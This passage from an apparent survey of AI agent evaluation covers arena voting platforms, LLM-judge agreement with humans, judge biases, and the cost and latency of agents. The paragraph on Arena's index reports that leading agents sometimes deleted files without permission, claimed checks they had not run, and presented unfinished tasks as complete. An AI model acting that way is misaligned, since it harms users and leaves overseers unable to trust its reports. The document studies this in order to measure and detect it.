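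*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this format to data analysis. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on the work of 12 models, using their own questions and data. Each agent produced a full report, and an average run took 12 minutes. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol. When voters gave reasons, 61% said the winning report was more complete, 49% said it was more accurate and 11% said it was faster.

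Voters also favoured reports with more figures and tables, and runs that took longer. For each of these features, a lead of one standard deviation over the rival was associated with about 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of winning, even after adjusting for which models were competing and for other features such as word count. These are only associations, so a longer run may have won because the agent did more useful work. The votes probably under-represent impatient users, because they come from people who waited for the results. When users stopped a slow run after its rival had finished, 81% of the stops came within ten minutes.

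In DSArena, the user chooses one of the two models and the platform chooses the other, so the comparisons are not fully random. DSArena hides the models' names and positions until the user votes, but a user who knows the chosen model's style might recognise it.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer through its screen. As in the OpenHands study, users ranked agents differently from fixed benchmarks, in some cases reversing the order. But correctness influenced votes most, though users also favoured agents that communicated well and corrected their own mistakes. Correctness may matter more to users when they can easily see it. Users can easily tell whether an agent has changed the right setting, but they may miss a statistical mistake in a well-illustrated report.

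Agent Arena, the largest of these platforms, doesn't rely on paired votes. Arena (2026), the company that grew out of the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, randomly assigns a model to each session and compares average outcomes. In one week, users brought it 160,480 tasks. The first version of its ranking, in June 2026, averaged five signals:

- whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval
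- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

The first three signals draw on users' reactions, and the last two come from the log. The ranking can therefore use sessions in which nobody clicked a rating button. However, a model could rise in the ranking by making fewer technical errors, even if its users were no happier. Arena changed the signals in November, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions.

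A large number of sessions doesn't correct for changes in the people judging them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that hadn't changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share stayed level in 2024.

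Those votes concerned chat, but the lesson probably applies to star ratings for agents, which are also absolute judgements. If an agent's average rating falls from 4.2 to 4.0 over a year, its users may simply have become harder to please. Running both versions during the same weeks, as the OpenHands study did, avoids this problem.

Developers can also design models to win votes. In April 2025, the arena's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version to the ranking.

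### Errors that users do not notice

Users of deployed agents rate work that test designers would not have thought to include, and the results affect them directly. A developer who approves a faulty program may have to repair it later, while a paid rater won't. But being affected by a hidden mistake doesn't help users see it.

In one DSArena comparison of two survival analyses (studies of how long something lasts before an event such as death or failure), a user preferred the one with better charts. Three model judges preferred the other, and two of them explained that it dealt properly with cases whose outcome was still unknown and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The judges identified 37 comparisons in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of them. This result could be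 due to chance, and the judges could be wrong about which reports were more correct, but it gives no sign that users were detecting the errors.

Arena found a similar pattern in chat. It used search agents to check more than two million claims from answers that people had voted on, and models' accuracy scores correlated only weakly with their human preference scores. A long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win the vote despite containing more errors. Arena now offers a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

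Users may not see errors in what an agent did. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent leaves part of a task undone and presents the result as complete. In October, Arena (2026) published an index based on 90,000 agent sessions, which found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena checks the sessions directly for these, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain.

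Predicting the missing ratings doesn't help with errors that users don't notice, because even a perfect predictor would reproduce the five stars that a misled user would have given. The most useful features in the OpenHands predictor were the tone of the user's messages and whether the session included a push, and a misled user may be cheerful and push the code. Expert graders can find some of these errors because they inspect the work for longer and know where to look.

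Timing makes the problem worse, because OpenHands asks for a rating as soon as the agent stops, before the user has had much chance to use the program. The lamp customer whose address the agent overwrote would also give it five stars that afternoon and discover the mistake only when her next order went to her sister's house. Asking again a few weeks later would catch some of these cases, though probably even fewer people would answer.

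## Tests of language models as substitute judges

Model judges can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other when the criteria for success are explicit. They do worse on open-ended questions, and some of the best published figures come from tests that favour the judge. In one prominent study, people's labels matched the judge's verdict much less often when they gave them before reading it than when they gave them afterwards.

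Evaluators use model judges mainly because people take a long time to read trajectories. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in two settings on 133 tasks in simulated iPhone apps, for a total of 1,596 runs of up to 50 steps each. If a person needed ten minutes per run, grading them all would take 266 hours, and each new model would add more. A model judge can grade many runs at once, and evaluators can run it again whenever they change the criteria.

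### How a model judge works

A simple judge needs only one prompt. In iOSWorld, for example, the judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, receives the task, a screenshot and the actions for every step, the agent's final answer, and a list of criteria (8.4 per task on average). It returns a verdict on the whole task and on each criterion, with reasons.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge for web tasks, which they call the Universal Verifier. For a typical run with 47 screenshots, it makes 65 calls to language models:

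1. A model writes the criteria from the task description alone.
2. A model scores the agent's log of actions against the criteria.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the most relevant few for each.
4. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots, drops any criteria that turned out not to apply, and scores the run again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence.
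5. A model looks for side effects that the criteria didn't anticipate.
6. A model decides whether the agent succeeded.

The criteria come first because, when an early version wrote and scored them in a single call, the model tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Scoring the run both with and without screenshots helps expose invented claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

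Badly chosen criteria can also cause a verifier to fail good work. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and then some songs by the performers. An early version of the verifier added criteria for ticket information and web links, which the user hadn't requested. The agent earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without the extra criteria, it earned 5 out of 6, above the pass mark of 80%. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria produced about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people.

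The verifier reports two results. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available, counting only the criteria that apply

The outcome is a yes/no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Suppose the mains-powered lamp is out of stock and the agent clearly tells the customer so. The agent could get full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because she still has a lamp that doesn't work. If the agent exchanges the lamp but overwrites her address, the outcome is also a failure, and the process score falls according to how serious the change was. Reporting both results helps a developer tell whether the agent or the situation caused a failure.

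### Explicit criteria and open questions

In iOSWorld, four people graded 128 runs by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. The language-model judge agreed with them on 89% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.77. Its kappa with each person ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, but this spread could easily be due to chance, since the highest comes from one disagreement in 27 runs and the lowest from eight in 47. Each person graded different runs, so the study didn't measure how well people agree with each other. Kappa was lower for other agents, at 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on 32 by Gemini 3 Flash.

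*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares its judge with human experts, which iOSWorld does not. The benchmark tests agents on tasks that require reading images and using tools, such as filling a shopping cart from product photographs. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, checks whether the agent completed the task, followed the details of the instructions, used tools validly, avoided side effects and reported accurate information. A run must pass all five checks. Three experts labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same evidence as the judge, including its instructions and a record of what had changed in the database.

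The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.78, and the judge's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.71. The difference between the judge and the experts is probably larger than these figures suggest, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. From the experts' average agreement of 89.3%, we can work out that they split two to one on about 16 runs. The average expert therefore differed from the majority on about five runs, while the judge differed on 14. (This second comparison is somewhat generous to the experts, since each expert's own vote counts towards the majority.)

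Because everyone had the same evidence, missing information can't explain the disagreements. But the experts were also applying the judge's instructions, so the study can't detect a bad definition of success.

Agreement was much lower in Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They used a language model to label 947,383 agent steps with activities such as planning, retrieving information or reflecting. One person labelled 56 of the steps for comparison. Kappa ranged from −0.16 for evaluating to 0.43 for retrieving information. The person and the model seem to have understood some labels differently. For example, the model found planning in 22 steps, compared with the person's 11, and found no use of memory, which the person found in 13.

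| Question | Human comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the phone agent complete the task? | One person per run | 0.77 |
| Did it meet each criterion? | One person per run | 0.69 |
| Did the image-reading agent complete the task? | Majority of three experts | 0.71 |
| Did the simulated user behave plausibly? | One person | 0.14 |
| What was the agent doing at this step? | One person | 0.30 |

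The last two questions have low values partly because they leave the most room for interpretation. The simulated user in MM-ToolSandBox also behaved plausibly in 90 of 100 conversations, so a few errors could change kappa substantially. Still, the judge caught only four of the ten bad conversations. It agreed with the person 77% of the time, whereas a judge that passed every conversation would have agreed 90% of the time. For the behaviour labels, 56 steps are too few for precise estimates, and with only one human annotator we don't know whether two people would have agreed any better.

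Comparing different criteria within iOSWorld avoids some of these problems. The judge agreed with people on all 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something. With the published categories combined, it disagreed with them on about 11% of criteria about actions, such as opening an app or sending a message, and 15% of those about meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and criteria from the same run are not independent. People have a similar difficulty. In Rosset and colleagues' study, pairs of people agreed less on whether the agent had worked well (kappa 0.45) than on whether it had succeeded (kappa 0.57).

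### Labels given before and after the judge's verdict

To test the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues had people label 106 runs of Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, on Online-Mind2Web. At least two people labelled each run without seeing the verifier's scores, then read its verdicts and scores and said whether they agreed.

| Outcome labels | Before reading the verdict | After reading it |
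|---|---|---|
| Agreement between verifier and people | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa between verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Successes, according to people, that the verifier failed | 62% | 35% |
| Failures, according to people, that the verifier passed | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa between two people | 0.57 | 0.53 |

People changed 34 of their verdicts, about one in six, nearly always from success to failure, and 33 of the changes brought them into agreement with the verifier. The published rates imply that people initially counted about 30 successes among the 106 runs and later about 17. The verifier passed about 15.

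Some of these changes were probably corrections, so the later labels may be more accurate than the earlier ones. One annotator had passed an agent that found the right set of neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list. The same annotator had passed a search for the cheapest suitable Porsche because the filters were right, then learned from the verifier that the results showed a cheaper car.

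But they are not independent evidence that the verifier is accurate, because a convincing explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, as in the experiments on raters. Researchers could separate persuasion from correction by showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with equally fluent reasons, or by asking new experts to judge the 34 changed cases without knowing the verifier's verdicts.

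The paper's main claim, that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, depends on which labels are used. The verifier's kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs of the verifier, was calculated from labels that people had revised after reading its reasoning. Against the earlier labels, its kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people. The comparison with rival judges has the same problem, because WebJudge's kappa of only 0.26 on these agent runs was also calculated from the revised labels. On a separate set of 140 agent runs that Microsoft's own experts labelled, kappa was 0.64 for the Universal Verifier and 0.44 for WebJudge. The verifier's developers had used those runs to improve it, so that comparison probably favours it too.

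The verifier passed only 5% of the runs that people had initially failed. But most runs were failures, so these false passes made up about four of its 15 passes, or roughly a quarter.

The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's reported success rate. On WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For an agent using GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. WebVoyager's judge is known to be lenient, but the Universal Verifier's figures may be too low, because it failed most of the runs that people initially passed in the Online-Mind2Web test.

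### Biases of model judges

Judges differ greatly in strictness, and a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. On the 128 iOSWorld runs, GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa with people was 0.77 and Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.79, but the full GPT-5.4's was only 0.51. It wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed one. Rosset and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced WebJudge's model, o4-mini, with the newer GPT-5.2. On their in-house runs, WebJudge then made fewer false passes but rejected so many more good runs that its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

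The judge's errors also depend on how it reads the trajectory. Jang and colleagues tried a version that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to show it. This version wrongly credited the agent with meeting 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole trajectory. If an agent booked a table and then cancelled it by mistake, the step-by-step version could easily count the booking as a success.

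Judges may also favour agents from their own model family. Ma and colleagues had three judges score the same runs. Compared with the Gemini judge, the Qwen judge gave Qwen agents success rates 6.8 percentage points higher on average, and other agents 1.3 points higher. That suggests favouritism, although the Qwen judge also gave Claude 4.5 Opus an extra 5.0 points. The Claude judge showed no clear preference for Claude agents. In iOSWorld, the GPT judge scored GPT agents an average of 3 points lower than the Gemini judge did. A judge's family therefore does not reliably predict the size or direction of its bias, so an evaluator should check by scoring a sample with a judge from another company.

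The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench found that model judges could also be biased towards whichever answer came first and towards longer answers. Evaluators can control for order by running each comparison both ways round. Length is harder to control for because a longer answer may contain more information. Narayanan found that a judge's scores for summaries varied with their length, but that length explained little of the difference between the systems that wrote them. Systems accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the judge's scores before an adjustment for length and 36.9% after it.

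### What a single agreement figure hides

Two papers from November 2026 show how the same judge can look better or worse depending on which items it rates and which people it is compared with. Both concern short texts, but the same problems could affect tests on agents.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, which are short notes that describe a change to a program. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with the median human rating, then compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because the median removes some of the noise in people's ratings. The study instead compared each person's rating with the median of the other people's ratings of the same item.

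The items were also grouped by how much people agreed. Six people and GPT-4 rated how well 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change, and the table shows Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings.

| Commit messages | Between individual people | One person against the others' median | GPT-4 against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All six ratings equal (85) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
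| Ratings up to one point apart (115) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Ratings further apart (200) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Overall, GPT-4 seems to do better than people if we compare its 0.75 with their 0.69, but not with 0.78. On the most disputed messages, its apparent lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 and is no longer statistically significant.

Even the remaining lead may come from how the researchers selected the messages. If we choose items because certain people disagreed about them, those people's agreement is bound to be low, but the judge's may not be. He and colleagues showed this with the code summaries by putting a human rater in the judge's place and selecting the summaries on which the two other raters disagreed. This human judge appeared to outperform the other two by 0.39 to 0.48, depending on the programming language. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead on the same summaries was only 0.26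 to 0.30. An apparent lead on disputed items is therefore poor evidence that a model judges better than people.

The same caution applies to items on which all the human judges agreed. Human agreement on these items is 1.00 by definition, so part of GPT-4's shortfall also comes from how the items were selected. The results for all items avoid this problem, and in all nine of those comparisons the best judge from the original study scored below the human baseline, though for readability the difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent improvement.

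This kind of analysis is possible only if several people rate each item. Ma and colleagues could separate the roughly 16 runs on which their experts disagreed from the 84 on which they agreed, but Jang and colleagues had only one grader per run.

In Narayanan's paper, how well a model judge agreed with human ratings depended on who the raters were. The judge was a Qwen model, and its scores were compared with those of the SummEval experts and crowdworkers, two groups whose ratings barely correlated with each other. The largest version of the judge correlated with the experts at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, but with the crowdworkers at only 0.03 to 0.07. Enlarging the model from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

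This judge agreed fairly well with the experts, but so poorly with the crowdworkers that a developer who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would have discarded it. Narayanan concludes that agreement depends on both the judge and the panel of raters. A paper that reports "agreement with humans" should therefore say who the humans were. For the lamp exchange, a judge could agree closely with the shop's policy experts and still predict poorly whether customers found the agent helpful.

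### A test for replacing people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal standard in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test asks whether a model is as good a substitute for the group's judgement as one of its members. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
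3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them, after a correction for the repeated tests.

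The allowance, ε, can decide the result. Suppose a model and a shop manager each grade 100 lamp exchanges. They are equally close to the other managers on 80, the model is closer on 6 and the manager is closer on 14. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.86 and the manager's is 0.94. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The model easily passes this comparison with an ε of 0.2 (*p* ≈ 0.004) but fails with 0.1 (*p* ≈ 0.33).

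This is a clearer standard than calling a kappa "substantial", because it compares the model with real people on the same items and makes the trade-off between quality and cost explicit. Ma and colleagues' 100 runs, each with three expert labels, would suit this test. But passing the test shows only that the model resembles the chosen panel. A model could pass by sharing the panel's mistakes, and the test doesn't measure whether the model is more lenient towards one agent than another.

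### When the judged quality is not the one that matters

Researchers can sometimes compare a judge's scores with a measured result. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gives agents problems from machine-learning research competitions and measures how well their solutions perform. The best agent in the original study closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry. The researchers also had a language model rate how innovative the solutions were, and found that these ratings did not track the solutions' performance.

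The judge's ratings were not a valid measure of whether the agent had made progress on the problem. The judge may still have been right about innovation, since an idea's originality doesn't determine how well it works. Human reviewers might have had the same trouble predicting performance from a description. When running a solution shows how good it is, an evaluator should run it and use a judge only for qualities that the run doesn't measure.

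### Consistency, scale and correction

Model judges are fairly consistent when they grade the same work again. Ma and colleagues used their judge three times on fixed sets of runs from two agents, and the success rates had standard deviations of less than one percentage point. The Universal Verifier varied more, partly because it wrote new criteria each time. Its kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 under identical instructions.

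Because model judges cost little, it is also practical to check conclusions with several of them. Ma and colleagues' three judges ranked ten agents in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, and all three put Claude 4.5 Opus first. Any of the three would probably have been good enough for choosing between agents that differ clearly.

The success rates themselves are less certain. The judges put Opus's at 48.8% (Claude), 53.5% (Gemini) and 58.5% (Qwen). An evaluator can try to correct such figures with a sample that people have graded. The earlier correction for raters who approve wrong runs needs one more term here: *m*, the share of good runs that the judge wrongly fails. With *a* and *f* again standing for the approved shares of all runs and of bad runs,

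true success rate = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

The Claude judge wrongly passed 3.6% of the runs that the experts failed and wrongly failed 27.3% of those they passed. The formula therefore raises Opus's success rate from 48.8% to about 65%.

| Judge | Reported success rate for Opus (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.8 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 53.5 | 55 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 58.5 | 54 |

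If the error rates were right for Opus, the three corrected figures should be about the same. They probably differ because the error rates come from only 100 runs, 20 for each of five agents, and because a judge can make different errors on different agents' work. An evaluator who needs an accurate success rate should have people grade a larger random sample of runs from each agent, including runs that the judge passed, and collect their verdicts before showing them the judge's.

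## Tool calls, waiting time and cost in the assessment

Two agents with almost the same success rate can differ more than tenfold in cost or fourfold in time. The success rate alone doesn't show these differences, which matter to the people who pay for the agent or wait for it. Overhead is easy to log but hard to compare fairly, and low overhead isn't always good, because some tool calls prevent mistakes.

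### What a run log records

A run log lists every call the agent makes to a tool or to its language model, with start and end times. For model calls, it also gives the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Evaluators can calculate the usual measures of overhead from these entries. In the table, the operator is the company that runs the agent.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who notices it |
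|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Count the agent's requests to outside programs | The operator, and users who can watch the steps |
| Retries | Count the calls that repeat an earlier one, usually after an error | The operator |
| Step ratio | Divide the agent's steps by the steps a competent person needs | The operator |
| Tokens | Add up input and output tokens over all calls to the model | The operator |
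| Time to first output | Subtract the time of the request from the time of the first visible output | The user |
| Total time | Subtract the time of the request from the time the task ends | The user |
| 95th-percentile time | Find the time within which 95% of runs finish | Users whose runs are slow |
| Cost per attempt | Divide total spending by the number of runs | The operator |
| Cost per success | Divide total spending by the number of successful runs | The operator |

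Users may still feel the operator's costs indirectly, through prices or usage limits.

The lamp exchange took 14 tool calls. If a shop employee would have needed ten, the step ratio is 1.4. Two of the three identical look-ups of the lamp's versions were unnecessary, but the second account look-up was a sensible retry because the first e-mail address was wrong. The total time of 95 seconds includes the time the customer spent typing her answers, so the agent's own share was smaller. An agent that wrote "I'm looking into it" after one second would have an excellent time to first output, but the customer would wait just as long for her exchange.

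Average waiting times hide slow runs. If 94 of 100 customers wait one minute and the other six wait ten, the average is 92 seconds, but the 95th percentile is ten minutes. Estimating the 95th percentile takes many runs, because in a test of 20 tasks it depends on the slowest one or two.

The cost of a run is

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + any fees for tools

Agents usually resend the whole history to the model at every step, so total input tokens grow faster than the number of steps. If the instructions take up 3,000 tokens and each step adds 500, a run of *n* steps uses 3,000*n* + 500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. Doubling a run from 14 steps to 28 therefore roughly triples its input tokens, from 87,500 to 273,000. In *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) counts retries and this growth among the hidden costs of agents and recommends reporting cost and latency beside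 the success rate.

### Nearly equal success at very different prices

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 models on 555 simulated business tasks in areas such as retail, payments and travel. A run passes only if it meets every requirement of its task. These can include making the right tool calls in the right order, replying accurately and leaving protected records alone.

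In the main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 tasks for $16.12, and Claude Opus 5 passed 459 for $191.00. Cost per success is the total divided by the passes, or equivalently

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

This gives about 3.5 cents for Flash and 42 cents for Opus, a factor of 12.

The five-task difference in success could easily be due to chance. Flash alone passed 50 tasks and Opus alone passed 45, and if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 68% of the time. But Flash also beat Opus in two further rounds, and averaged 85.5% over all three against 83.3% for Opus, so it may well be slightly better at these tasks. Either way, a company with similar tasks has no reason, based on these results, to pay 12 times as much for Opus.

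Cost per success is less helpful when success rates differ a lot. The last column of the next table adds an invented $2 charge for each failure, as if an employee had to take over.

| Model | Passed | Total cost | Cost per attempt (cents) | Cost per success (cents) | Total with $2 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 357 | $2.14 | 0.4 | 0.6 | $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 448 | $4.77 | 0.9 | 1.1 | $219 |
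| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | $16.12 | 2.9 | 3.5 | $198 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | $191.00 | 34.4 | 41.6 | $383 |

GPT-4.1 Nano has the lowest cost per success even though it failed 198 tasks. Once failures cost $2 each, it becomes the most expensive of the four. Cost per success includes the money the operator spends on failed runs, but not the later costs of those failures.

Mistaken verdicts also distort cost per success. Each success that an automatic check misses, like those in Dong and colleagues' audit, makes an agent look more expensive than it is.

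### Where the steps and the time go

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) studied why agents that operate a computer through its screen were slow. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate would take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds.

One study timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. GTA1 spent about 97% of its time on calls to a large language model, which planned several possible actions and judged which was best. Taking screenshots, clicking and typing accounted for about 1%. Steps late in a run could take three times as long as early ones, because by then the prompt contained the whole history.

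Much of the effort in failed runs was repetition. GTA1 took 100 steps trying to make Bing the default search engine and failed, and 72 of those steps were in loops. In the longest loop, the planning model's plan to open the list of search engines was correct, but a smaller model that converts such plans into screen positions repeatedly output a point near the browser's tabs. That loop alone took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

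To measure surplus steps, two graduate students wrote out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and checked that it worked. Abhyankar and colleagues then combined success and efficiency in one score:

weighted efficiency score = average over all tasks of (*r* × human steps / agent steps) × (1 − average steps on failed tasks / step limit)

Here *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The best of 16 agents succeeded on 41.4% of tasks and had a weighted efficiency score of 15.6%. The efficiency score fell to 9.6% when the human sequences counted several actions taken from one screenshot as a single step.

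Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary, but the true surplus could be much smaller. Those figures are the success rate divided by the two scores (41.4/15.6 and 41.4/9.6), and the scores also include the penalty for long failures. Suppose the agent used half its step limit on failed tasks, so that the penalty halves its score. An average ratio of human to agent steps of 0.75 on the successful tasks would then be enough to produce the 15.6% score, and that ratio means the agent needed only about a third more steps than a person.

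Agents have become much faster since then. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed 56 combinations of model, settings and controlling software on 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. At its low setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. These scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates. Kimi K3 matched the score of Astra's high setting but took 4.4 times as long.

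An agent can finish sooner when it thinks more. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it acts. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised it from low to medium for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the model wrote two and a half times as many tokens, but the average time per task fell from 492 seconds to 268 and the score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, the model often repeated actions that had already failed, and it needed 56 steps per task, compared with 33 at medium effort.

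For the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same change nearly doubled the time on the same tasks without raising the score. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder benchmark, the change raised the score from 35.3% to 59.9%. In an earlier study, however, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. That study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Developers therefore have to test the setting on the intended tasks.

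Faster software can also slow an agent down. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time the desktop system needed per task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but GPT-6 Astra's average total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. The agent sometimes received a screenshot before the program had reacted to its last action. In one run, it opened a "Save As" window that did not appear in the screenshot, and it requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

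### Why the figures are hard to compare

Banerjee and colleagues used list prices from 25 September 2026, but the price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is an introductory offer that ends on 31 December, and the price for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion. Flash's price would have to rise about twelvefold before it cost as much per success as Opus, but smaller gaps between models could disappear within months.

Caching also complicates the cost figures, because providers often discount input that repeats an earlier prompt, as most of an agent's input does. Banerjee and colleagues priced every token at the full rate, cached or not. This treats all the models alike, but it doesn't estimate what a company would actually pay, and it probably overstates the cost of long runs the most. Even if caching had cut Opus's bill by 80%, it would still have been $38, more than twice Flash's undiscounted cost.

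*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 2,400 research tasks, keeps price changes from affecting cost comparisons by applying one frozen price list to every agent's logged token use. An agent tested last year can then be compared on cost with one tested today, even if neither could now be run for the listed amount. When real prices change, anyone with the token counts can recalculate the costs.

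Published token counts also let readers check reported costs. Abhyankar and colleagues report an average cost of $2.43 per task for GTA1, but the tokens and prices they list for the 39 tasks add up to about $307, or $7.87 per task. They don't explain the difference.

Some models have no price per token. Banerjee and colleagues ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on their own hardware and left the cost of each blank. The cost of such a model depends on the machines and how busy they are. Both also affect speed, and a provider can make a model faster or slower without changing its name.

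Evaluators also need to agree on when timing starts and stops. Aggarwal and colleagues start timing when the agent receives the task and stop when it finishes or reaches a limit, which excludes the time spent preparing the computer and scoring the result. They ran every test on the same kind of virtual machine and logged the agent's time separately from the desktop system's, which keeps a slow shop database from making the agent look slow.

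The software around the model also affects its score and running time. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 61.8% in 74 seconds when Aggarwal and colleagues connected it directly, and 75.6% in 145 seconds when they ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At high effort, the direct connection was faster and scored slightly higher. A cost or time figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, settings and software.

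The cost of running an agent also depends on the customer. When Banerjee and colleagues changed the language model that played the customer, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 37% more tokens, while its success rate stayed at 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 14% fewer tokens. Two companies could measure quite different costs for the same agent just because one has more talkative customers.

### Columns, frontiers and deadlines

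The simplest way to present overhead is to put success, time and cost in separate columns and let readers decide what matters to them. This requires no assumptions, but it is unwieldy with 56 combinations to compare.

A cost-success frontier shortens the list. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Much of the case for judging agents this way comes from *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Bragg and colleagues cite it for the point that even a simple trick, such as running an agent several times and taking the majority answer, can buy accuracy with money. Suppose an agent answers yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is correct with probability

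0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Accuracy rises by about five points and the cost triples. A ranking by accuracy alone would present this as a better agent.

Of the 13 priced models that Banerjee and colleagues tested, only GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are on the frontier of cost and success. Luna succeeded on 91 more tasks than Nano for an extra $2.63, or 3 cents per additional success. Flash succeeded on 16 more than Luna for an extra $11.35, or 71 cents each, so it is worth the extra money if avoiding a failure is worth more than 71 cents. In the three-round averages, Flash leads Luna by about 30 tasks, which would lower the cost per additional success to 38 cents if total costs stayed the same.

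This shows that a lucky run can put an agent on the frontier or push another off it. GPT-6 Astra's score at its low setting had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five repetitions, and some neighbouring scores on Aggarwal and colleagues' frontier differ by less than a point. The frontier also depends on the tasks. On the OSWorld tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash equalled Astra's best score of 91.6% in about the same time, for $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra reached 75.0% for $7.39 per task, while Flash scored 59.9% for $2.91.

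Some uses have a natural time limit, and there an evaluator can count only the successes that arrive in time:

success within *D* seconds = runs that succeed and finish within *D* seconds / all runs

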